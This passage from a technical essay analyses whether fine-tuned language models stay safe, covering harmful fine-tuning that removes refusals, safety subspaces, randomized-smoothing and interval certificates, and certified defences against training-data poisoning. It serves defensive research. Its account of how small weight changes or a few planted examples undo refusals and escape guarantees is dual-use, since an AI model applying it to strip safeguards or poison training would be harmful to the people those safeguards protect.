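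The proof also has a gap. It subtracts a $t^3$ remainder from a $t^4$ main term, and the remainder can exceed the main term at small $t$, where the law is supposed to hold. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is ten times as large as $t^4$. The toy model avoids this problem because its safety loss has no cubic part. It may be possible to repair part of the gap. If the first movement has exactly no effect on the skill, the $t^3$ part must be zero, because otherwise the loss would be negative on one side of the checkpoint. The loss then starts at the fourth power or later, but the model's own curvature adds another $t^4$ term that could increase the damage or cancel some of it.

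Even if the $t^4$ law holds, it describes only the case where the first movement avoids the sensitive directions. When that movement points partly into them, the same paper finds that damage grows as $t^2$, which is much larger than $t^4$ early in training.

### The empirical test

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To look for a few sensitive directions, they calculated gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 numbers for each block of weights, and used them to build an approximate $F_i$. The eigenvalues dropped sharply, as predicted. But if each answer contributes one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the method guarantees part of the drop.

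They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each resulting model, $\Delta W^\top F_i\, \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the compressed change in the weights. A high score means the change lies largely in sensitive directions. When they used full fine-tuning, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful examples scored much higher than ordinary data. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking Alpaca instructions, which did a lot of damage without a clearly higher overlap score. Other researchers had selected these instructions because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples.

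With LoRA adapters, the score no longer clearly tracked harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which an $F_i$ calculated before training does not capture.

The test supports the claim that changes in sensitive directions do more harm, at least for full fine-tuning. It provides no evidence for or against the fourth-power law, because nobody measured how the damage grew with training time. The score is also not quite a forecast, because computing it requires the weight change from a completed training run.

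### Whether safety has directions of its own

Some defences try to protect safety by blocking weight changes in certain directions. These directions and all their combinations form a linear subspace. The defences work well only if that subspace matters mainly for safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such subspaces in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their candidates were the main directions in which alignment training had moved each base model. They repeated the work with models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

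They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. This part made up the same share of the update for both kinds of data. It raised both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness more than an equally large part in randomly chosen directions did. The candidate directions strongly affected the models' behavior, but they were not specific to safety.

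Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 74% to 81% and the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the candidate directions from such updates lowered accuracy and harmfulness together. When they compared the main directions of whole updates on the aligned models, the harmful update was more similar to the mathematics update than to the alignment update. They found no safety region in the models' activations either, since harmful prompts sometimes produced activations more like those from mathematics prompts than those from other harmful prompts.

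These results are evidence against directions that affect only safety, at least linear ones. The argument by Springer and colleagues needs only sensitive directions, which the results do not count against, because a direction can strongly affect both refusals and mathematics. But if the sensitive directions also affect mathematics, initial orthogonality is less plausible, because training on mathematics would move the weights along them from the first step and the damage would follow the faster $t^2$ law. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups define their directions differently.

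*AsFT* identifies an alignment direction, the direction in which safety training moved the model. Llama-2-7B stayed safe 13 times as far along this direction as along the harmful direction, Qwen-2-7B 44 times as far and Gemma-2-9B 67 times as far. The paper calls the resulting safe region a narrow safety basin.

It then treats every direction at right angles to the alignment direction as potentially harmful, because the harmful updates were almost exactly at right angles to it. That inference is too broad, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost every random direction is also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and random directions leave safety intact. Only a few of the directions at right angles are harmful. The alignment direction isn't entirely safe either, since moving backwards along it eventually restores the unaligned model.

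Still, the defence built on this idea, which penalizes movement away from the alignment direction, reduced harmful answers in the paper's tests of adapter training on Llama-2-7B. On a news-classification task with up to 20% harmful examples mixed in, an average of 4.1% of answers were harmful, against 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was about the same. On school mathematics with 10% harmful examples, the share fell from 56.0% to 14.4% and accuracy rose slightly. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction did not help.

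This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that harmfulness and usefulness fall together. One possible explanation is that they removed directions from a finished update, whereas a penalty during training lets the model learn the task in some other way. *AsFT* therefore gives some reason to think that a company running the training can steer it towards safer descendants. But a 14.4% rate of harmful answers is still high, and people who download published weights don't have to apply the penalty.

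### Drift under ordinary fine-tuning

The seven fine-tuning runs by Springer and colleagues also show how unevenly everyday training data affects safety. A Gemini model scored answers to 520 harmful AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the table gives the averages.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
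| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The Llama adapters trained on summaries and on mathematics left harmfulness unchanged, although Springer and colleagues say that all fine-tuning increased it. The same mathematics problems damaged Qwen's safety more than any other harmless random data did. Part of the difference between the models may come from the learning rate, which was twice as high for Qwen. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on school mathematics made a larger Qwen 3 model safer.

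The training method mattered as much as the data. The selected Alpaca instructions did almost no harm to Llama's safety when it was trained with an adapter (1.18) but a great deal with full fine-tuning (3.70), so a company that tested only adapters would have approved the data. Nobody could have predicted these scores from the subject of the data alone. Judging ordinary customers' models therefore requires sampling real training runs that use the same methods as the customers.

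Distances show why a weight ball is no substitute for such samples. Chen and colleagues measured how far several changes moved Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| The developer's own further-trained version | 152 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Harmful examples (AdvBench), learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |

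If the last row describes the ten-step run that collapsed the refusals, a ball small enough to exclude it would also exclude the gentler Alpaca run. A ball large enough to include the developer's own update has a radius about 2,000 times the distance to the harmful model. Most models sampled at random from that ball would probably still refuse harmful requests, so a claim that the average model there is safe could well be true, but it would be false to claim that every model there is safe.

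## Certificates for bounded changes to the weights

Nobody can test every model in a weight ball, so a claim about all of them needs a proof. A certificate is a bound that holds for every member of a defined set, under stated assumptions. The certified radius is the largest distance from the checkpoint at which the bound still guarantees the property. Researchers compute such bounds either by tracking how much each number inside the network could change, or by averaging the scores of many randomly perturbed copies of the model. Only the averaging method has scaled to language models with billions of weights, and the radius it certifies for them is tiny.

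### Tracking ranges through the layers

The deterministic method lets each weight lie anywhere in an interval, such as its present value plus or minus $\epsilon$. It computes the range of values that each unit in the first layer could take, combines these ranges with the intervals for the next layer's weights, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no choice of weights within the intervals can change the classifier's answer.

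*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020) treated changes to the weights as a new kind of attack and showed how to compute a bound of this type efficiently. It also noted a connection with quantization. Rounding moves each weight by a limited amount, so a certificate for intervals that contain the rounded weights also covers the rounded model.

The ranges widen with depth because small changes in many layers multiply. Suppose a chain of layers has one weight each, every weight is 1, give or take 0.1, and the input is 1. After one layer the output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. After 10 layers it lies between 0.35 and 2.59, and after 30 between 0.04 and 17.4. These ranges are exact, because setting all 30 weights to 1.1 does give 17.4.

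In wider networks, the computed ranges can also be wider than the true ranges. Suppose two units both copy a number that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that keeps only the ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The CROWN algorithm reduces this problem by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions of earlier units, so quantities that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bounds.

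Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to networks whose weights are intervals. CROWN bounds each unit's output with an upper and a lower line, and the sign of the weight that carries the output forward determines which line is used. If that weight's interval includes zero, the sign is unknown and the method falls back on a plain range for that unit. The lines therefore help least when the permitted change is larger than the weights.

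Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, found a bound that needs no search. They look at the margin, the gap between the scores of two classes. If every weight in one layer before the last may change by up to $\epsilon$, the margin changes by at most

$$\epsilon \,\|z\|_1 \,\Big(\prod_k R_k\Big)\, \|w_i - w_j\|_1$$

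$\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values entering the changed layer, so each unit in that layer changes by at most $\epsilon\|z\|_1$. For each layer between the changed one and the last, $R_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit, which limits how much that layer can magnify an error. The final factor gives the same kind of limit for the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ that produce the two scores. Tsai and colleagues assume that the activation functions never decrease and never magnify a difference, which is true of common choices.

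If only the last layer changes, the bound is $2\epsilon\|z\|_1$. With 1,000 units entering that layer, an average value of 1 and a margin of 2, the answer survives any change below 0.001 per weight. Changes to earlier layers are much harder to certify. If each unit has 1,000 incoming weights with an average size of 0.01, then $R_k$ is at least 10, and ten such layers multiply the error bound by at least 10 billion. The bound then cannot rule out that a change of one billionth per weight overturns the answer. Tsai and colleagues also extend the bound to changes in several or all layers, and use it as a training penalty to produce networks that better tolerate such changes.

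For a language model, the classes would be all the words and word fragments it can print. To certify one refusal to one request, an examiner would need to show that the margin stays positive at every word of the refusal. The method is far from achieving this. The theorems of Tsai and colleagues cover feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output to the next, and their appendix covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Nobody appears to have computed a useful interval certificate for a language model with billions of weights.

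*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction, rather than a region in which the prediction is safe. The formula applies to any network architecture, but it depends on the maximum rate at which the output can change with the weights. For a large language model, that rate is very high and hard to bound.

### Averaging over noise

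Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by replacing the model's score with its average over random noise, which cannot change sharply. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the most scalable certification method. Most work on it adds the noise to a model's input, such as an image, but the mathematics is the same if the noise is added to the weights.

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Bansal, Chiang and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to weights to protect watermarks, which are hidden marks that let a developer recognise copies of its model. They proved that removing the mark requires moving the weights by more than a certain distance.

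For safety, take any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Make a noisy copy of the model by adding to every weight a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the average score over all such copies. Now take any other weights $\theta'$ at distance $d$ from the checkpoint, and make noisy copies of those in the same way. Their average score is at least

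$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the checkpoint, with the same shape in every direction. Moving the centre a short way shifts the cloud, but most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one. The average can change only as much as the two clouds differ. That difference depends on how far the centre moved, so the result holds regardless of the direction, the data that caused the move or the intentions of the person who chose it.

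The exact figure comes from the worst possible network. A share $1 - p$ of the original cloud fails the test, and the most damaging arrangement puts all of these failures beyond a flat wall perpendicular to the direction of movement. Along that direction, the cloud is a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and the wall is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. Moving the centre by $d$ towards the wall reduces this distance to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) - d$, which gives the formula. No network can do worse, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network.

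An examiner can't average over infinitely many copies, so she has to estimate $p$ by sampling. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the usual procedure, which is to use in the formula a lower bound on $p$ that holds at a stated level of confidence. If she draws fresh noise and one random request for each trial, 29 safe answers in a row show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.9, but showing that it is at least 0.99999 takes about 300,000 in a row.

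### A certificate for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the theorem to Qwen2.5-7B in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an early version of the study that measured the safety basins of Qwen and other models. They estimated that with $\sigma = 0.003$ the average score on the AdvBench refusal test is at least 0.9. The table gives the resulting guaranteed score at several distances, and what it would be if $p$ were higher.

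| Distance from the checkpoint | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.99999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.071 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $p = 0.9$, the guarantee falls to one half at a distance of about 0.0038, but a model that answers half of all harmful requests is not safe. If a verdict of safe requires a score of at least 0.8, the certified radius is only 0.0013.

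The last distance in the table matters most because it is how far Chen and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning run moved the model. That is about 18 times the distance at which the guarantee drops to one half. Their gentler Alpaca run moved the model 65 times that distance, the standard Alpaca run about 800 times, and the developer's further training some 40,000 times. A single AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a model of this size by about 0.08, so the certificate runs out well within the first step of ordinary training.

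The noise moves the model by about 250, far more than the certified radius, but hardly any of that movement lies along any one direction. The certificate has to hold in the worst direction, so the radius is a small multiple of $\sigma$, whereas the length of the noise is $\sigma$ times the square root of the number of weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the noise is about 65,000 times as long as the radius. For a model with 100 times as many weights and the same $\sigma$ and $p$, it would be about 650,000 times as long.

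Chen and colleagues' estimates of the basin's width disagree, as the previous section noted. Taking the widest, 0.01, and keeping $p$ at 0.9 moves the halfway point out to 0.013, which is still less than a fifth of the distance to the harmful model. Choosing $\sigma$ carefully gains little, because smaller noise raises $p$ but divides the distance by a smaller number, and the two effects largely cancel.

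Chen and colleagues give another way to see how small the radius is. A model multiplies each incoming word or word fragment by a table of weights, so swapping one fragment for another has the same effect as a particular change to that table. The certificate therefore also covers small changes to the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it covers swaps between certain punctuation marks and special symbols, and many swaps that add or remove the space before a word, but only a small fraction of all possible substitutions.

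The radius bounds a distance. It would give a lower bound on the effort needed for recovery only if someone showed that covering that distance takes effort, but the attacker chooses the learning rate and can cover it in a single step.

### Noisy copies, one benchmark and a choice of coordinates

The bound applies to the average score of noisy copies of the modified model. The modified model itself can be unsafe even if most of those copies are safe. A customer who fine-tunes the model therefore benefits from the bound only if whoever runs the model adds noise to its weights.

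Even then, one noisy copy can be worse than the average. Chen and colleagues give a theorem for a single copy, but it subtracts a penalty of $L\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $L$ is the steepest rate at which the original model's score changes with its weights. They acknowledge that the gradient of a neural network has no bound, which is the reason for smoothing. Even if the original score were no steeper than the limit the theorem guarantees for the smoothed one, $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\sigma)$, the penalty at 95% confidence would be 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1, leaving almost nothing of the guarantee.

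A weaker statement needs no such constant. If the average over noisy copies is 0.9, at most a fifth of them can score below one half, since otherwise the average would be lower. This is weak assurance for an operator who keeps one copy and uses it for months, because the chance of having a bad one could be as high as one in five. Drawing fresh noise for every request avoids relying on a single copy, but it means altering billions of weights each time.

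The score counts refusals on one published list of harmful instructions. A model could refuse all of them and still give bad medical advice or leak private facts, and each further property needs its own $p$. The theorem works for any number between 0 and 1 that an examiner can compute from a set of weights, so it would also apply to a score for a model's goals, but nobody has one. A certificate for refusals therefore does not show whether the system's goals would survive the same change.

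The radius also depends on which weights are used to compute a given function. For example, the two-weight models $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ from the section on testing outputs give identical answers. Suppose we add noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to each weight and accept a copy if its output for an input of 1 is within 0.5 of the correct value, 1. Only $(1, 1)$ gets a certificate, because more than 99% of its noisy copies pass, compared with about 38% for $(10, 0.1)$, where the noise in the second weight is multiplied by 10.

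This is partly an advantage, because a test with noise in the weights can tell these two models apart, which no test of outputs could do, and it correctly marks as fragile the one that responds sharply to training. But a supplier can also change the certified radius without changing the model's behavior, so radii are comparable between models only if the examiner first puts the models into the same standard form. An interval certificate is even more sensitive to the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates preserves distances, so a ball remains the same ball, but a box made of one interval per weight becomes a different set of models.

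### Training with noise

Since the radius grows in proportion to $\sigma$, the obvious way to increase it is to make the model tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues propose a small change to training that does this. At each step, the trainer adds fresh random noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. The model thus learns to perform well over a range of nearby weights.

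Chen and colleagues tried adding noise during fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the models in their basin experiments, with four passes over a dataset of conversations and noise of 0.005 or 0.01 per weight. The models trained this way could still hold a basic conversation under noise that reduced the original model to incoherent text. But they performed only about as well as a model trained on the same conversations without pretraining. The noise had in effect erased what the model had learned from general text, and fine-tuning with noise didn't restore it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method should be used in pretraining, as they did with some success in the later experiment described in the previous section.

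Chen and colleagues say that basins can easily be made five times as wide. I don't think this would be enough, even if it held for the safety of a large model, which they did not test. Five times the noise at the same $p$ moves the halfway point from 0.0038 to 0.019, but the harmful model is 0.071 away. For the certificate to reach the standard Alpaca run, the model would have to keep its refusals under noise of about 2.5 per weight, about 800 times the level they established.

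Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about large models. They suggest that a model with enough weights could learn new tasks while staying inside the guaranteed region, because the ability to fit data depends more on the number of weights than on how far they move. The theory they cite doesn't establish this. It gives only an upper limit on what a network can fit when *each* weight may vary by about $\sigma$, so it doesn't guarantee that the network can fit anything in particular. The certificate also requires the combined movement of *all* the weights to be about $\sigma$, which is far more restrictive for a model with billions of them.

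### Forcing fine-tuning to stay close

A company can limit how far training moves the model, rather than widen the safe region. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs*, by Chen and colleagues at IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, studies the case where the trainer minimises the loss on the customer's data subject to $\|\theta - \theta_s\| \le \epsilon$, where $\theta_s$ is the aligned model. By the bound described earlier, the safety loss can then rise by at most $L_s\epsilon$, where $L_s$ is the model's local sensitivity.

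This has the form of a certificate, but the value of $L_s$ is assumed rather than measured, and the cliff in the worst direction suggests that the true value is very large for refusals. Smoothing can be seen as a way to obtain such a constant by construction, but it requires adding noise.

The IBM-led group also derived what the customer gets in return. Write $g$ for the gradient of the customer's loss at the aligned model and $L_f'$ for how quickly that gradient changes nearby. Their theorem promises an improvement of at least

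$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2L_f'}$$

so a task on which the aligned model still has a lot to learn, and therefore a large gradient, benefits most. The radius does not appear in this expression, although it has to matter, because a model that may not move at all cannot improve. The promise can hold only if the ball has room for a step of length $\|g\|/L_f'$. In a smaller ball the improvement is at most about $\epsilon\|g\|$.

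This gives an estimate of how much a customer could learn inside the radius certified for Qwen2.5-7B. If the gradient has a length of 1, moving by 0.0038 lowers the loss by about 0.0038. That raises the probability of each correct word by roughly 0.4% of its previous value, which is too little for any customer to pay for.

In its experiments, the group used a much looser restriction, a loss penalty proportional to the squared distance from the aligned model. Without a hard limit, a strong enough pull from the customer's data could still move the model any distance from the aligned one. The penalty preserved a Llama-2 model's earlier training well but reduced its capability more than mixing in data from that training did (see the section on defining the reachable set).

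Mixing in data works better the more that data resembles the original. In a comparison of two replacement datasets with identical questions but different answers, the one with answers from GPT-4, which had also written the original answers, preserved more of the earlier training. The harm to performance on the customer's new task depended on how much that task overlapped with the old data. It was smallest for a dataset of code edits, which had little in common with the general instructions in the first round of training. But mixing in data restricts only the measured loss on that data, so it doesn't guarantee where the weights end up.

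A distance limit is so restrictive because it treats every direction alike. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) restrict only some directions in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They run harmful prompts with safe refusals through the model, record the activations entering each layer, and rotate that layer's weights into coordinates aligned with the main patterns in those activations. Then they freeze the coordinates to which the refusals are most sensitive and fine-tune the rest on the customer's data.

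Freezing weights in the rotated coordinates preserved safety much better than freezing the original weights. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a customer task and scored its safety under direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, where lower scores are safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 53.84. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the original weights gave 33.95, and freezing half of the original weights gave 18.43. Freezing only 10% in the rotated coordinates gave 14.67.

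This seems more promising than a ball for a company that wants its customers' models to be both useful and safe. But it is not a certificate, because the unfrozen coordinates can change by any amount. Since every layer feeds into the next, a large enough change in them can undo a refusal that depends on the frozen ones. Kim and colleagues measured the result but did not prove a bound on it.

All of these restrictions also need the cooperation of whoever runs the training. A company that hosts fine-tuning is in the best position to impose them, because it can limit how far the weights move, freeze parts of the model and add noise when it serves the result, and customers who want to misuse the model can't remove these restrictions. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to accept a training penalty that makes the model worse at what he wants, or to add noise afterwards. If the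 certified radius is 0.0038, he only has to move the weights further than that to escape the guarantee.

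## Certificates for bounded changes to the training data

A certificate over a weight ball must cover changes that no realistic training run would make, which is partly why the certified radii are so small. A developer who runs the training herself can ask for a narrower guarantee, because she fixes the starting checkpoint, the learning rate and the number of steps, and outsiders can influence the model only through the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and find it hard to vet. The developer needs to know whether the trained model would still be acceptable if outsiders had planted or altered up to $n$ of the examples.

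### Carrying an interval through training

The interval that Sosnin and colleagues compute for each weight (see the section on defining the reachable set) comes from a method they call Abstract Gradient Training. Before training, both ends of the interval equal the checkpoint's weight. At each training step the algorithm then does four things:

1. It runs each example in the batch through the network with interval weights, as in the previous section, and gets a range for each output.
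2. It works backwards from those ranges to a lower and an upper limit on each example's gradient. These limits allow for anything the adversary did in earlier batches.
3. It finds the largest and smallest average gradient that the adversary could cause by tampering with the current batch.
4. It lowers the bottom of each weight's interval using the largest average gradient, and moves the top using the smallest.

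The third step depends on what the adversary can do. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) covers three kinds of tampering: limited changes to up to $n$ examples, deletion of up to $n$ examples, and replacement of up to $n$ examples with any others the adversary chooses.

Substitution is the hardest, because a single absurd example can have an enormous gradient. The trainer therefore has to clip, which means cutting every number in every example's gradient back to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. If $\delta_i^U$ is the upper limit for example $i$ in a batch of $b$, the average gradient is then at most

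$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } \delta_i^U \;+\; n\kappa\Big)$$

The upper bound on the gradient is its value when the adversary removes the $n$ examples that lower it most and adds $n$ that raise it as far as clipping allows. The algorithm computes this bound for each weight separately. A real adversary has to choose the same $n$ examples for all the weights, so the bound is valid but too pessimistic.

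The intervals are valid if, weight by weight,

$$\theta^L \le \text{Train}(\theta, \tilde{D}) \le \theta^U \quad \text{for every } \tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{T}(D)$ is, as before, the set of possible tampered datasets. The starting intervals are valid and each step keeps them valid, so the final ones are too. Now let $J$ be any measure of harm, such as the share of test questions that a model gets wrong. The main theorem is that

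$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J(\text{Train}(\theta, \tilde{D})) \;\le\; \max_{\theta^L \le \theta' \le \theta^U} J(\theta')$$

The most harmful dataset produces weights inside the intervals, so the worst weights in the intervals are at least as harmful. We can therefore certify a box of weights instead of searching over datasets, which would be impossible. The ranges widen with depth, as they did in the previous section.

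An examiner must be able to compute $J$ from the weights, which at present rules out measuring a system's goals. A guarantee of stability is also weaker than a guarantee of safety. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish predictions that no tampering can change from predictions that no tampering can make wrong. If the clean data already weaken a model's refusals, as ordinary instruction data sometimes do, a perfect stability certificate would show only that poisoning can't change that result.

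### A one-weight example

A model with a single weight shows why the method fails over long training runs. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the clipping level is 1, and the adversary can replace one example in every batch of ten. Suppose also that moving the weight by some amount changes each example's gradient by at most that amount (a smoothness constant of 1).

Let $d$ be the furthest that either end of the interval can lie from the weight in the clean run. In the next step, the gradients can differ from the clean ones for two reasons. The examples that the adversary left alone now meet a different weight, which changes the average gradient by at most $d$. The replaced example can swing from $-1$ to $1$, which changes the average by at most 0.2. Multiplying by the learning rate gives

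$$d_{t+1} \le d_t + 0.1\,(d_t + 0.2) \quad\text{and so}\quad d_T \le 0.2\,(1.1^T - 1)$$

Clipping also gives a trivial bound. Each run moves by at most 0.1 per step, so after $T$ steps the two runs are at most $0.2T$ apart, even if the adversary supplied all the data.

| Steps | Bound from the intervals | Trivial bound | Limit on the true shift for squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
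| 20 | 1.15 | 4.0 | 0.19 |
| 39 | 8.03 | 7.8 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 60.7 | 12.0 | 0.22 |

After 10 steps the analysis is worth having. From step 39 it is worse than the trivial bound, so it no longer matters that the adversary controls only a tenth of the data. (The actual algorithm also clips its gradient limits, so its interval would widen exponentially until about step 25 and then by 0.2 per step, as fast as if the adversary controlled everything.)

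The last column is for a loss equal to half the squared distance between the weight and a target, with no clean gradient reaching the clipping level. A weight that is too high then has a higher gradient, which pulls it back down, so the true shift can't exceed about 0.22. The interval method doesn't capture this because it keeps only the two ends of each interval. In the fourth step it combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient, which occurs only at the lowest weight. In a real network some of the growth may be real, since small differences early in training can grow, but the method doesn't separate that part from the rest.

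A smaller poisoning budget helps only modestly. If the adversary can replace only one example in 10,000, the bound becomes $0.0002\,(1.1^T - 1)$, which overtakes the trivial bound at step 123. Cutting the budget a thousandfold therefore keeps the bound useful for only about three times as many steps, whereas fine-tuning runs can last for thousands. Sosnin and colleagues report the same difficulty in practice and say that meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual.

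### Networks and budgets certified so far

The largest budgets have been certified for very small networks. Sosnin and colleagues obtained a meaningful limit on the error of a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicts household electricity use, even when the adversary could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch.

They also fine-tuned a small image network, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, to recognise another kind of retinal disease. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed the new disease, and any of those could be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning, so the certificate no longer guaranteed any benefit from fine-tuning. A third model, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image, has four convolutional layers followed by three more. In both cases they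 retrained only the final layers, which limits how much the model can change.

Much of the looseness comes from the intervals. One test in the 2025 paper used a classifier with ten weights, trained on 128 points, and let the adversary flip one label. The interval method took about two seconds and gave the ten intervals a total width of 339.7. An exact optimisation over all 14 batches gave 15.3, and trying every possible flip confirmed that a real flip could reach each limit. But the exact method took 54 minutes even for this small model, and its running time rises steeply with problem size.

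None of these networks is a language model. The closest is a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights stayed fixed, converted each review into the numerical summary that the network takes as input.

### Voting, noisy labels and differential privacy

Another family of certificates avoids following the training at all. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and answers every question by majority vote. Each planted example sits in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. If the winning answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, no $k$ changes to the data can alter the result as long as

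$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

The factor of 2 is there because a corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If 700 of 1,000 models choose one answer and 200 choose another, the first answer withstands 249 changes. The argument doesn't depend on step counts, layers or learning rates, so the developer can train for as long as she likes. She doesn't need to start with clean data, because the count limits the difference between the vote she got and the vote she would have got without the planted examples.

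On a standard test with handwritten digits, the voting method that Sosnin and colleagues compared with their own used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while theirs took a few seconds. The voting method gave the stronger guarantee in every setting they tried, but that guarantee covers only the committee as a whole, not any single checkpoint. Serving the committee also requires running all 3,000 models for each answer.

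Randomized smoothing over labels applies the argument about noisy weights to the training data. The trainer in effect flips labels at random, trains on many of these noisy copies and takes the most common prediction, which a few deliberate flips can't change much. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the method applies only to linear models and to tampering with labels, so it can't handle a planted document. Applying it directly to a neural network would mean retraining on every noisy copy of the dataset. Abstract Gradient Training beat randomized smoothing only when few labels were flipped.

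Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, also limits poisoning. The trainer adds random noise during training so that replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any outcome. In the simplest form, for any set $S$ of possible models and any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example,

$$\Pr[\text{Train}(A) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\text{Train}(B) \in S]$$

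A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. With $k$ replaced examples, the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$. Suppose clean training gives an unsafe model with probability 0.001 and $\epsilon = 1$. One planted example can raise this probability to at most 0.0027, and five can raise it to at most 0.15. With seven, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound stays below 1 for up to 69 planted examples.

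Unusually, this guarantee holds for any set of models $S$, including "models with bad goals", even though nobody has a test for which models belong to it. It would limit how much poisoning can raise the probability of training such a model. But it doesn't give the probability of getting one from clean data, which nobody knows, and the noise usually makes the model perform worse.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
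|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | One ordinary model, with up to $n$ examples altered, removed or replaced | Usually less than twice the normal training time, but the bounds become useless in long runs |
| Voting | The committee's answer to a given question, for any kind of tampering | Training, storing and running many models |
| Smoothing over labels | The smoothed prediction of a linear model, for changed labels only | Doesn't cover neural networks or planted text |
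| Differential privacy | The probability of any kind of outcome from training | Noise in training, and a bound that grows exponentially with the number of planted examples |

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers have tended to state poisoning budgets as percentages of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), for example, records the amount of poisoned data in each study this way. If an attack's success depends on this percentage, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text.

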